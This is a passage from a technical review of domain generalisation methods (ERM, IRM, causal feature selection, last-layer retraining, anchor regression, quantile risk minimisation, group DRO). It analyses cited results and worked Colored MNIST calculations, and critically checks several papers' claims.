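With b = c = 1, the attribute gets a weight of 50%. Raising c to 30 reduces that to about 3%, so ERM nearly recovers the invariant predictor. Zheng and Teng trained one model on three domains with c between 1 and 3, and another on thirty domains with c between 1 and 30. As they expected, the second model came closer to the true relationship.

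But the second set of domains also has a noisier attribute on average. If c were 30 in every domain, the domains would not differ, and ERM would still almost ignore the attribute. The example therefore shows that ERM drops an uninformative attribute, not that it drops an attribute because the domains differ.

The same problem affects their Colored MNIST experiment. When colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other, ERM's accuracy in the reversed domain was 28.3%. When Zheng and Teng lowered the 80% to 50%, accuracy rose to 49.5%. The change made the domains more different, but it also lowered colour's agreement in the pooled data from 85% to 70%, which is below shape's 75%. Two identical domains with 70% agreement would produce the same pool, and because ERM ignores domain labels, it would learn the same predictor from them.

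Their theorems do not support the stronger claim, because they cannot be correct as written. They limit the share of domains in which an estimate can be badly wrong, and the limit approaches zero when there are many domains and the divergence is the largest allowed. The limit is supposed to hold for *any* estimate, but a predictor that inverted every label would be wrong in every domain.

A narrower point does help the case for ERM, which is that varied domains protect it when they dilute the correlation in the pool. Even then the protection was incomplete, because a network trained on greyscale digits reached 64.5% in the reversed domain, 15 points more than ERM. IRM gained more than ERM from the varied domains, rising from 15.2% to 57.4%.

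### Sixteen tasks with named features

Researchers cannot easily use image benchmarks to test whether discarding features is a mistake, because nobody can list the features a network uses. In a table of survey or hospital records, each column is a named feature, so researchers can remove some columns and retrain the model. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with at least one domain held out of training.

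They sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as *causal* only if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences it. The *arguably causal* set adds features that may both influence the label and be influenced by it, and features whose influence on the label is plausible but uncertain. The third set contains every feature.

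For diabetes, where the domains were racial groups, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease were in neither set because diabetes raises the risk of both. Nastl and Hardt call such features anti-causal.

They tuned tree ensembles, neural networks and specialised methods on each set, using validation data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the full set gave the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new domain. The arguably causal set was likewise at least as accurate as the causal set in all 16. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the training domains to the new domain with all features than with causal features. The reverse was true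 only for hospital mortality, where the predictor using causal features always gave the majority answer.

In the five tasks with anti-causal features, predictions from those features alone were no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of the tasks they were extremely poor in the new domain. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This supports the view that a feature can be worth keeping even if it predicts poorly on its own.

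On the diabetes task, all the plotted predictors, including a constant guess, are within roughly one percentage point of each other in the new domain, while on the income task the range is closer to 20 points. *When Shift Happens*, a follow-up by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), provides averages for the same three feature sets on eight of the tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. XGBoost is a tree ensemble, and VREx penalises differences in loss between training domains.

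| Method | Training domains: causal | Training domains: arguably causal | Training domains: all | New domain: causal | New domain: arguably causal | New domain: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
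| VREx | 54.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For XGBoost, the best method here, using every feature instead of only the causal ones adds 7.1 points in the new domain. The arguably causal features account for 6.8 of those points, and the rest add only 0.3. With three of the five methods, the arguably causal set does slightly better than the full set. The evidence against training only on a short, conservative list of causes is therefore much stronger than the evidence against training on a longer list that includes the arguable ones. The figures are averages over five random hyperparameter settings, so the low scores for IRM and VREx may partly reflect poor tuning.

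The conservative lists were sometimes very short. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt kept five of 7,491 features. To check whether sorting mistakes could explain their result, they removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tested 500 random subsets per task. They trained 468,000 models for these checks, in addition to 42,000 for the main results.

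Almost no subset of the features did better than the full set. The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Several subsets did better on it, and all of them left out the feature that records which skill the question tests. That feature is almost certainly a cause of whether the pupil answers correctly, so the exception doesn't support selecting only causal features.

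Specialised causal methods did not improve on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them. Algorithms that search the data for causes usually found none. Invariant causal prediction, for example, identified causes in one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it.

These results challenge the use of the minimax theorem, but Nastl and Hardt say they do not dispute the theorem itself. A test on one new domain per task cannot show what would happen in the worst domain. The study also directly tests only Bühlmann's version of the argument, in which the inputs cause the label. It bears indirectly on Li and colleagues' version, in which the stable feature is the animal's shape, because Nastl and Hardt's scheme would class that feature as anti-causal.

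Nastl and Hardt suggest a theoretical reason for their result. They write that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the predictor with the lowest classification error in one domain has the lowest error in all of them. This needs a further condition, that either the weights depend only on the features or the features determine the label completely. Without it, Colored MNIST is a counterexample. Its domains are positive reweightings of each other, but the best answer for a green 3 is 0 in the first domain and 1 in the reversed one. The claim is correct with the condition added, but the condition excludes the kind of change that worries the other side.

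### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features in the causal set were often the unstable ones. For the three tasks with the largest gaps, they used Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains. In the income task, place of birth and race counted as causal, but their relation to the label changed a great deal. The same was true of age and difficulties with memory or sight in the public health insurance task. For many features outside the causal sets, the relation hardly changed.

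A true causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, so either the features were sorted wrongly or some unrecorded factor was interfering. On this reading, the full set did better because it contained more stable features, as the theory of invariance would predict. The reply explains the result but doesn't overturn it. Machlanski and colleagues did not rerun the tasks using only features chosen for stability, so their work doesn't show whether such a set would have beaten the full one.

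They did run a simulation in which the label is

$$y = ax + s\,(\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r}) + \text{noise},$$

where x is the causal feature, **r** holds the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. The full model predicted better when s stayed at 1, and the causal model predicted better when s became −1.

The formula also gives the value of s at which the two models perform equally well. Suppose x and **r** are independent with mean zero, and let V be the variance of $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$. Apart from noise, the full model has a mean squared error of $(1-s)^2V$ and the causal model has $s^2V$, so the full model is better whenever s is above one half. This is the clearest argument for ordinary training, because a relation can lose almost half its strength in the new domain and still be worth using at full weight. The causal model is better whenever s is below one half, even if the relation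 does not reverse.

### Hidden confounding

The unrecorded factor that Machlanski and colleagues mention is central to Reddy and colleagues' explanation. A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable U that influences both the features and the label. In the food-stamps task, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states, the relation between income and food stamps will differ too, even though income is a genuine cause.

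Reddy and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which the label rose with the feature within every domain, but the hidden variable U had a different average in each. In a regression on the pooled data, the label fell as the feature rose. IRM, VREx and group DRO produced similar errors. Adding summary statistics of each domain's features to the regression corrected the direction, and adding another feature that carried information about U improved the predictions further.

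A non-causal feature can therefore help in a new domain. The relation between features and label is stable once U is known, so a feature that partly reveals U brings the predictor closer to that relation. For instance, the other benefits a household receives might indicate how generous its state is. The extra features would then be useful because they stand in for a missing cause. This is a narrower reason to keep them than the claim that predictive features generally stay predictive.

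Reddy and colleagues also try to prove that under hidden confounding a model should learn relations specific to each domain. They write $\phi(X)$ for the features a model extracts, $\hat{Y}$ for its prediction and E for the domain, and use the mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = I(\phi(X);Y \mid E) - I(\phi(X);Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

In words, a prediction is as informative as the features are *within* a domain, minus whatever the prediction fails to use.

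The equation does not hold in general. Suppose each of two domains has a fixed hidden bit, the feature and the label each copy it nine times out of ten, and the feature only slightly influences the label. The feature agrees with the label about 82% of the time in the pooled data, so it is a good predictor there, but it is almost useless for predicting the label within either domain. The right-hand side is therefore close to zero, while the left-hand side is not.

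Their evidence that hidden confounding affects the real data sets is also weak. They find every kind of shift that hidden confounding would produce, but other causes could produce the same shifts. For seven of the eight data sets, their estimate of how much information the domain adds about the label, once the features are known, is about 2. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information, so these estimates cannot be right. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders.

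The practical advice has some independent support. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) studies the case where the probability of the label given the input differs between domains. It acknowledges that ERM on pooled data is consistently hard to beat on benchmarks. But it proves that ERM is suboptimal under this kind of shift and that a version given domain information as an extra input, which is still ordinary training, can do better.

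### Retraining only the last layer

Another defence of ERM is that, although its predictions fail under correlation shift, the fault lies in a small part of the network. The last layer of a classifier takes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. If those layers already represent both the bird and the background, new weights in the last layer might be enough to repair the classifier.

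Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested networks on Waterbirds, where about 5% of the training pictures show a bird on the unexpected background. An ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. A network trained without any birds on unexpected backgrounds rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

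These models had all started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. Earlier work had found, on data of this kind, that networks use only the simplest feature. In some cases the networks misclassified every image in the worst group, yet a linear classifier could still recover the harder object from their internal features. The linear classifier failed when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the harder objects were cars and trucks from small photographs, so a network can learn a complex feature too poorly for a linear classifier to recover it.

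Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data with ordinary ERM.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and attribute is equally common.

The table compares the results with those of group DRO, which here uses attribute labels throughout training. The two new data sets are MultiNLI, where negation words are associated with contradictions between sentences, and CivilComments, where mentions of certain social groups are associated with toxic comments. Figures are accuracies in per cent.

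| Data set | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: retrained | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Retraining roughly matches group DRO on three of the four data sets, with a tiny fraction of the compute. Average accuracy falls by 0.7 to 4.9 points because the model gives up an attribute that usually helps.

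The result supports ordinary training only as a way of learning features. The repaired classifier is fitted to a balanced sample, so it has the same target as the methods that try to isolate the direct effect. Building that sample also requires knowing which attribute is spurious and labelling it for at least a few hundred or thousand examples. Kirichenko and colleagues answer that nearly all competing methods use such labels for tuning, and that anyone who has them should also use them for training. They also cite later work that replaces the balanced sample by giving more weight to held-out training examples with a high loss.

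Retraining only the last layer does not always stop a network from relying on spurious features. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, choosing the shape in only 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, last-layer retraining can improve accuracy in the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

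## The case for limiting the attribute's influence without removing it

Refitting the last layer on balanced data lowered average accuracy because it discarded an attribute that usually helps. Removing the attribute protects against domains where it misleads, but wastes information if the correlation never vanishes or reverses. The third position therefore starts from the fact that the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk depends on which shifts are possible. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, summarise the earlier theory as showing that predictors that use only causes are worst-case optimal when the set of shifts is rich enough, but that other predictors can be more accurate when the shifts have bounded strength.

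### Colour agreement between 60% and 90%

Suppose we know that colour in Colored MNIST will agree with the label in 60% to 90% of cases in every domain. Shape agrees in 75% of cases, as before. The best predictor for the 60% domain adds log-odds of ±ln 3 for shape and ±ln 1.5 for colour. It therefore gives odds of 4.5 to 1 for the label that shape suggests when colour agrees with shape, and 2 to 1 when it doesn't.

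This predictor's average cross-entropy is 0.425 nats on images whose colour matches the label and 0.730 nats on the others. In a domain where colour agrees with the label in a share c of cases, its risk is therefore

$$R^c = 0.425\,c + 0.730\,(1-c) = 0.730 - 0.305\,c.$$

This predictor's risk falls as c rises, so its worst domain in the range is the one at 60%, where its risk is 0.547 nats. It is the best predictor for that domain, so every other predictor has a risk of at least 0.547 nats there, and none can have a smaller worst case over the range. This is the earlier minimax proof with the 60% domain in place of the balanced one.

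The table compares this predictor with one that uses only shape and with the one ERM learns from the usual training pool, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. Risks are in nats, and guessing has a risk of 0.693.

| Predictor | 90% agreement | 60% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the 85% pool (ERM) | 0.286 | 0.697 | 0.834 | 1.381 |
| Best for the 60% domain | 0.456 | 0.547 | 0.578 | 0.700 |
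| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

If the range is widened to include 50%, the predictor tuned to 60% has a risk of 0.578 in the new domain, which is worse than using shape alone. Shape alone is the best predictor for the 50% domain and has the same risk in every domain, so by the same argument it now has the lowest worst-case risk. The benefit of using colour shrinks gradually as the lower limit falls towards 50%. At 55%, limited use of colour still reduces the worst-case risk, but only by about 0.004 nats.

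Even with the lower limit at 60%, the worst-case gain is only 0.015 nats. Most of the benefit comes in domains where colour is more reliable, such as the one at 90%, where the gain is 0.107 nats. The benefit is entirely in the predictor's confidence. The predictor tuned to 60% follows shape whenever the cues disagree, so its accuracy is 75% in every domain, the same as with shape alone. Colour could raise worst-case accuracy only if the lower limit were above 75%.

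### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a linear method with one adjustable setting for how large a shift to guard against. It uses an *anchor* A, a variable that may influence the rest of the system but that nothing in the system influences, such as an indicator of which laboratory produced the data. The method splits the prediction error into the part that A predicts linearly, written $P_A$, and the remainder. If A encodes the domain, the first part is simply the average error in each domain. The coefficients minimise

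$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

γ sets the penalty on errors that vary with the anchor. At γ = 0 the method ignores differences between domains, and at γ = 1 its two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, which gives least squares. As γ grows towards infinity, the solution approaches that of instrumental-variables regression, a standard method for estimating causal effects. This limit is the causal solution only if the anchor affects the label solely through the inputs and is unrelated to any hidden cause.

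The main theorem is that, in a linear causal model, this objective equals the largest mean squared error over a set of additive shifts. These shifts lie in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and their squared size is at most γ times that seen in training. Choosing γ therefore means choosing how strong a shift to prepare for.

In the paper's example, a hidden variable H affects both input and label:

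$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the other three variables are standard normal. Minimising the objective gives b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The coefficient is 1.67 for least squares, 1.29 at γ = 5, and 1 for the causal solution. The table gives the mean squared error, calculated from the same equations, when a new domain replaces A with a fixed shift t.

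| Predictor | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal solution (γ → ∞) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal solution has the same error however large the shift t is, but it beats anchor regression only when t exceeds about 3.5. For someone confident that shifts will stay below √5 (about 2.24), γ = 5 is the best choice because it has the smallest worst-case error over that range.

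The causal coefficient can also fail to protect against shift at all. In a second example, where the shift acts on the hidden variable instead of the input, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the causal coefficient did worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift strength they plotted.

Anchor regression does not solve Colored MNIST, though, because it guards against shifts that move variables up or down, while the domains of Colored MNIST differ in how closely colour follows the label. If we code shape, colour and label as ±1, each averages zero in every domain, so the anchor predicts none of the error and the method gives the least-squares answer for every positive γ.

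Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, relax the linear model by letting its coefficients vary at random and allowing shifts in the label itself, again up to γ times the strength of those observed. They prove that, except in a negligible set of cases, a single predictor has the smallest worst-case risk and can be recovered with enough data.

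### Quantile risk minimisation

If nobody can name the largest possible shift, one alternative is to ask for good performance in most domains. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat training and test domains as random draws from one population of domains. Each predictor f then has a distribution of risks over that population, and the method minimises a high quantile of it:

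$$\min_f \; \inf\{\,t : \Pr_e\big[R^e(f) \le t\big] \ge \alpha\,\}.$$

Setting α to 0.9 selects the predictor with the lowest 90th-percentile risk across domains. Setting it to 1 minimises the worst-case risk, ignoring domains with zero probability, and setting it to 0.5 minimises the median risk.

The algorithm, EQRM, estimates the distribution from the risks in the training domains and smooths it, so that its upper tail extends past the largest observed risk. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of domains and the number of examples per domain grow. They also prove that as α approaches 1, EQRM finds the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is equal in all domains. This is the causal predictor if four conditions hold: the label is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, the loss is squared error, the causal predictor's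 own risk is the same in every domain, and the domains differ enough to rule out every other candidate.

Colored MNIST shows how α limits the use of colour. One version of EQRM fits a normal curve to the training risks, so the quantile is their mean plus z sample standard deviations, where z depends on α. Any predictor's risk in these domains is linear in colour agreement. With training domains at 80% and 90% agreement, the quantile therefore equals the predictor's risk at an agreement of about 0.85 − 0.071z, provided that the predictor does worse when colour agrees less often. Setting α to 0.9 means preparing for 76% agreement, and setting it to 0.99 means preparing for 69%. Preparing for 60% requires an α of about 0.9998, and dropping colour altogether requires about 0.9999996.

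With only two training domains, α isn't the probability of success in a new one, and Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning is less precise when domains are few. It still works as a control. When training began with some ordinary ERM steps, EQRM reached 71.4% accuracy in the reversed domain, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on greyscale digits. From a random start, it reached 53.4%.

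A fairer test needs many domains. The iWildCam data set has 243 camera traps for training and 48 for testing. The table gives the loss across the test cameras.

| Method | Average | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

EQRM also improved the average, although its objective does not guarantee this. The researchers suggest that the sample of test cameras may be unrepresentative or harder than the training set. On a data set of molecules with over 40,000 test domains, EQRM with α = 0.99 had a worst loss of 7.16, compared with 16.04 for ERM, while its average loss was slightly higher, at 0.053 compared with 0.051. The quantiles reported for IRM, group DRO and CORAL on this data set are incompatible with their reported averages, so only the comparison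 with ERM is usable. On five DomainBed data sets, EQRM's average accuracy was 64.1%, between ERM's 63.3% and CORAL's 64.6%. Each has four or six domains, too few to measure a quantile.

### Relearning the attribute in the test domain

A predictor could make full use of colour if it could find out what colour means in the new domain. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), by Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, shows how to do this with unlabelled test images. The method, stable feature boosting, uses predictions from the stable features as provisional labels, or *pseudo-labels*, and relearns the unstable features from them. It needs three conditions:

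- **Stability.** The probability of the label given the stable features is the same in every domain.
- **Informativeness.** The stable features help predict the label in the test domain, however weakly.
- **Complementarity.** Within a domain, the stable and unstable features are independent once the label is known.

Pseudo-labels contain errors, but under these conditions the errors can be corrected exactly. Let $\hat{Y}$ be a pseudo-label drawn at random with the probability that the stable predictor gives, and let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the shares of correct pseudo-labels in classes 0 and 1. Then, for unstable features $X_U$,

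$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] = \frac{\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_U] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

In Colored MNIST, pseudo-labels predicted from shape are correct 62.5% of the time in both classes. Only 10% of red digits in the reversed domain have label 1, but because of pseudo-label errors, 40% have pseudo-label 1. The formula corrects this to (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, the true share. The method then adds the log-odds from colour to those from shape and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which would otherwise be counted twice.

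The stable predictor need only be slightly better than chance, although a weaker one requires more unlabelled data. The paper proves that, with enough unlabelled data, the adapted classifier becomes the best possible for the test domain. In the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a network trained on labelled images from that domain. Adding pseudo-labels to ERM did not help in a similar synthetic test, where accuracy stayed at 9.9%, presumably because ERM's pseudo-labels contained the same errors.

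The benefits were smaller on real images. Adaptation raised accuracy on the sketches in PACS from 69.7% to 71.8%. On Camelyon17, a medical data set, all the methods performed about equally when properly tuned. Complementarity may not hold in such data, although the method reached 88.6% accuracy on a synthetic task that violated it.

This approach needs a stable predictor before it can start, so it depends on methods that remove the attribute. The predictor's probabilities must also be accurate. Because the approach uses unlabelled data from the test domain, it is a form of domain adaptation and can't help with the first image from a new hospital.

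Zuo and Wang use unlabelled data for the simpler decision of whether to include an unstable input at all. In their example, the label depends on two causes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, but only $C_2$ is observed. Another input, X, is a noisy measure of $C_1 - C_2$, so it helps estimate $C_1$. When all the variables and noise terms are standard normal, including X lowers the mean squared error from 2 to 1.5. If a new domain adds noise to X, the variance of X rises. The method can learn to drop X in such cases from training domains with similar disturbances.

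The better predictor can't always be identified from the inputs. Suppose the average of X is 2 in the new domain instead of 0. If the cause is a rise in $C_1$, the predictor with X has an error of 2.5 and the one without it has an error of 6. If X itself has drifted, say because of a faulty instrument, the errors are 2.5 with X and 2 without it. The inputs have the same distribution in both cases, but the better predictor differs. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of the inputs is sufficient in such cases. Their method outperformed fixed sets of inputs in two applications, but the gains were small in one of them, predicting income from census data.

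### Bounds from a causal diagram

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* trains against the worst domain that a causal diagram allows. It specifies which mechanisms may change rather than setting a numerical limit on the shift. To bound a classifier's risk, it searches over all causal models that reproduce the training data and keep the other mechanisms fixed. For discrete variables, the paper proves that searching models with a finite number of parameters is enough and that the resulting bound is the tightest possible. For images, it uses neural networks to represent the mechanisms.

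One example supports limiting an unstable attribute without removing it. The label records whether the sum of ten input bits is odd, but a hidden cause flips the label 20% of the time. Another bit, W, indicates almost perfectly whether the flip occurred, though it may stop doing so in a new domain. A final bit, Z, copies the label 90% of the time and copies W otherwise. The causal predictor uses only the ten bits and is wrong 20% of the time in every domain. A predictor that also uses W is wrong 1% of the time in one training domain and 4% in the other, but about 90% of the time in the worst domain the search found.

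Z alone is the best classifier, and the paper's algorithm chose it. It lets the unstable bit influence the answer, but only one time in ten. The search found a worst-case risk of 5%. A hand calculation gives 10%, because W could disagree with the label every time, but that is still half the causal predictor's risk.

On Colored MNIST, the algorithm alternated between generating a bad domain and retraining on all the domains generated so far. The first generated domain had an almost perfect link between green and label 1, so the retrained classifier used colour. The second reversed the link, and the classifier's error there was close to 1. Trained on both, the classifier used shape and reached a worst-case error of about 0.25, the same as a classifier trained on greyscale digits. Group DRO's was 0.90. The comparison is uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because the other methods could not use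 the diagram.

The result is the shape-only predictor because this diagram allows the colour mechanism to change in any way, including a full reversal. Directly justifying some use of colour would also require stating how far its mechanism can change.

### When the range is wrong

Those who would remove the attribute reply that nobody knows how low the agreement between colour and label can fall. Training domains with 80% and 90% agreement might suggest that it never falls below 80%. If so, the best predictor for the 80% domain has a worst-case risk of 0.415 nats, well below the 0.562 nats of a predictor that uses shape alone. But the predictor for the 80% domain follows colour on every image, so in the reversed domain its accuracy is 10% and its risk is 1.17 nats, almost as bad as the original failure.

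A limit can also be implicit. Kim and colleagues' method assumes that the rule linking images to labels in the test domain is a mixture of rules estimated from the training data. If all of those rules rely on colour, this assumption excludes a domain where the correlation between colour and label is reversed.

In linear models, the direction of future shifts causes as much trouble as their size. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies a linear model in which domains differ by additive shifts in the inputs. If the new shifts may go in directions that never varied in training, several models fit the training data equally well but imply different worst-case risks. The paper proves that existing robust methods are suboptimal in this situation. On gene-expression data, as the share of test data from unseen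 environments grew, these methods fell further behind one that accounts for the ambiguity. This result also weakens the case for removing the attribute, since methods that search for an invariant predictor face the same ambiguity.

Quantile methods do not require an explicit limit, but they assume that training and test domains are independent draws from one population. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They propose training on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals and deploying the system in all US hospitals. This would make the assumption more credible, but it would be expensive and would not cover new hospitals. They add that the usual alternative, assuming that only certain kinds of shift can occur, is hard to justify and impossible to test in practice.

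A cautious limit does less damage if it turns out to be wrong. In the fully reversed domain, the predictor tuned to 60% agreement keeps its 75% accuracy, and its risk of 0.700 nats is only slightly higher than that of guessing. Its risk is lower than that of shape alone wherever agreement exceeds about 55%. If new domains are either reversed or like the two training domains, its average risk is also lower unless more than 40% of them are reversed. Someone who cares about average risk could therefore make limited use of colour without being sure that reversals never happen, but this would not be safe for someone who must guard against the worst domain.

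## Can the training domains show which attribute will change?

Removing or limiting an attribute's influence requires knowing which attribute it is. Training domains can reveal this if the attribute's link to the label differs between them. In Colored MNIST, the best log-odds for colour are ln 9 (2.20) in the "+90%" domain and ln 4 (1.39) in the "+80%" domain, while those for shape are ln 3 (1.10) in both. Anyone who thinks to compare colour with shape can see this difference with 250 images from each domain, since the gap between 90% and 80% agreement of colour with label is then about three times its standard error.

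A network receives pixels rather than a list of features to compare across domains, so it can find colour only through colour's effect on the training objective. That effect is weak. Even someone who knows an image's label and colour can name its domain only 55% of the time. If colour agreed with the label in 85% of cases in both domains, that figure would be 50%, and comparing the domains could not distinguish colour from a stable feature.

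### Without domain labels

The difference between the domains also can't help if nobody recorded which domain each example came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with the Colored MNIST pool, where shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases and colour in 85%. This pool could come from two domains where colour agrees 80% and 90% of the time and shape always agrees 75% of the time. It could also come from two domains where shape agrees 80% and 70% of the time and colour always agrees 85% of the time. Shape is the stable feature in the first case and colour in the second, but the pooled images and labels have the same distribution in both.

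Lin and colleagues built a data set called MCOLOR for the second case. In its test domain, shape agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. LfF (learning from failures) gives more weight to examples that a first network gets wrong. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses a first network to guess the domains.

| Method | Uses domain labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
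|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL assumes that the first network relies on the unstable cue. It does well on Colored MNIST because this assumption holds there, but the assumption is wrong for MCOLOR. Lin and colleagues prove that any pooled distribution could also have been produced by another process with different stable features, so pooled data alone cannot identify which features are stable.

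Their own method replaces domain labels with extra information about each example, such as when or where someone recorded it. It uses this information to split the examples into the groups that make the unstable features look as unstable as possible. The extra information has to be of the right kind. Suppose it recorded whether step 2 of the Colored MNIST recipe had flipped the label. Shape would then be right for every image in one group and wrong for every image in the other, while colour would agree with the label 85% of the time in both, so the method would keep colour. Arjovsky and colleagues had similarly warned about splitting data on arbitrary variables. They also point out that researchers often destroy useful domain information, as the makers of MNIST did when they shuffled together NIST digits from different groups of writers.

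### Minimising the worst training loss

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) uses domain labels to minimise the largest loss in any training domain. This resembles the worst-case criterion, but its maximum covers only the training domains. In Colored MNIST, the lowest accuracy in any training domain is 80% for the colour-only rule and 75% for the shape-only rule, so group DRO selects the colour-only rule, whether the loss is classification error or cross-entropy.

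More training time or a larger network would not help. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard regularity conditions, the group DRO solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses, so group DRO is close to ERM with different weights on the domains. In any mixture of these two domains, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time, which is more often than shape does.

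Group DRO's good results on Waterbirds and CelebA came from groups defined by label and attribute, such as land birds on water, rather than by domain. A classifier that relies on the background fails completely in such a group, so group DRO penalises it heavily. However, someone had to name the attribute before these groups could be defined.

### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM, as mentioned earlier, looks for a representation Φ for which the same final classifier w is best in every training domain. Write $w\circ\Phi$ for the predictor that applies w to the output of Φ. The condition is then

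$$R^e(w\circ\Phi)\;\le\;R^e(v\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every classifier } v \text{ and every training domain } e.$$

Among the pairs of Φ and w that meet this condition, IRM picks the one with the smallest total risk over the training domains.

A representation that contains only shape meets the condition, but one that contains only colour does not, because its best classifier uses log-odds of 2.20 in one domain and 1.39 in the other.

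The condition is hard to enforce directly, since checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem in each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, treats Φ as the whole predictor and multiplies its output by a number w, fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2.$$

The penalty is the squared slope of the loss with respect to w at w = 1, where w multiplies the predictor's log-odds. A colour-only predictor fitted to the pooled data uses log-odds of 1.73. Multiplying them by 1.27 would lower the loss in the "+90%" domain, and multiplying them by 0.80 would lower it in the "+80%" domain, so neither slope is zero. Both slopes are zero for the shape-only predictor.

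For the predictor that ERM learns from the pool, the two squared slopes add up to only about 0.007, while ignoring colour raises the summed loss by about 0.42. The penalty weight λ must therefore exceed about 60 for the shape-only predictor to score better than ERM's. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the original experiment used a weight of about 91,257, which came from a random search over 50 trials.

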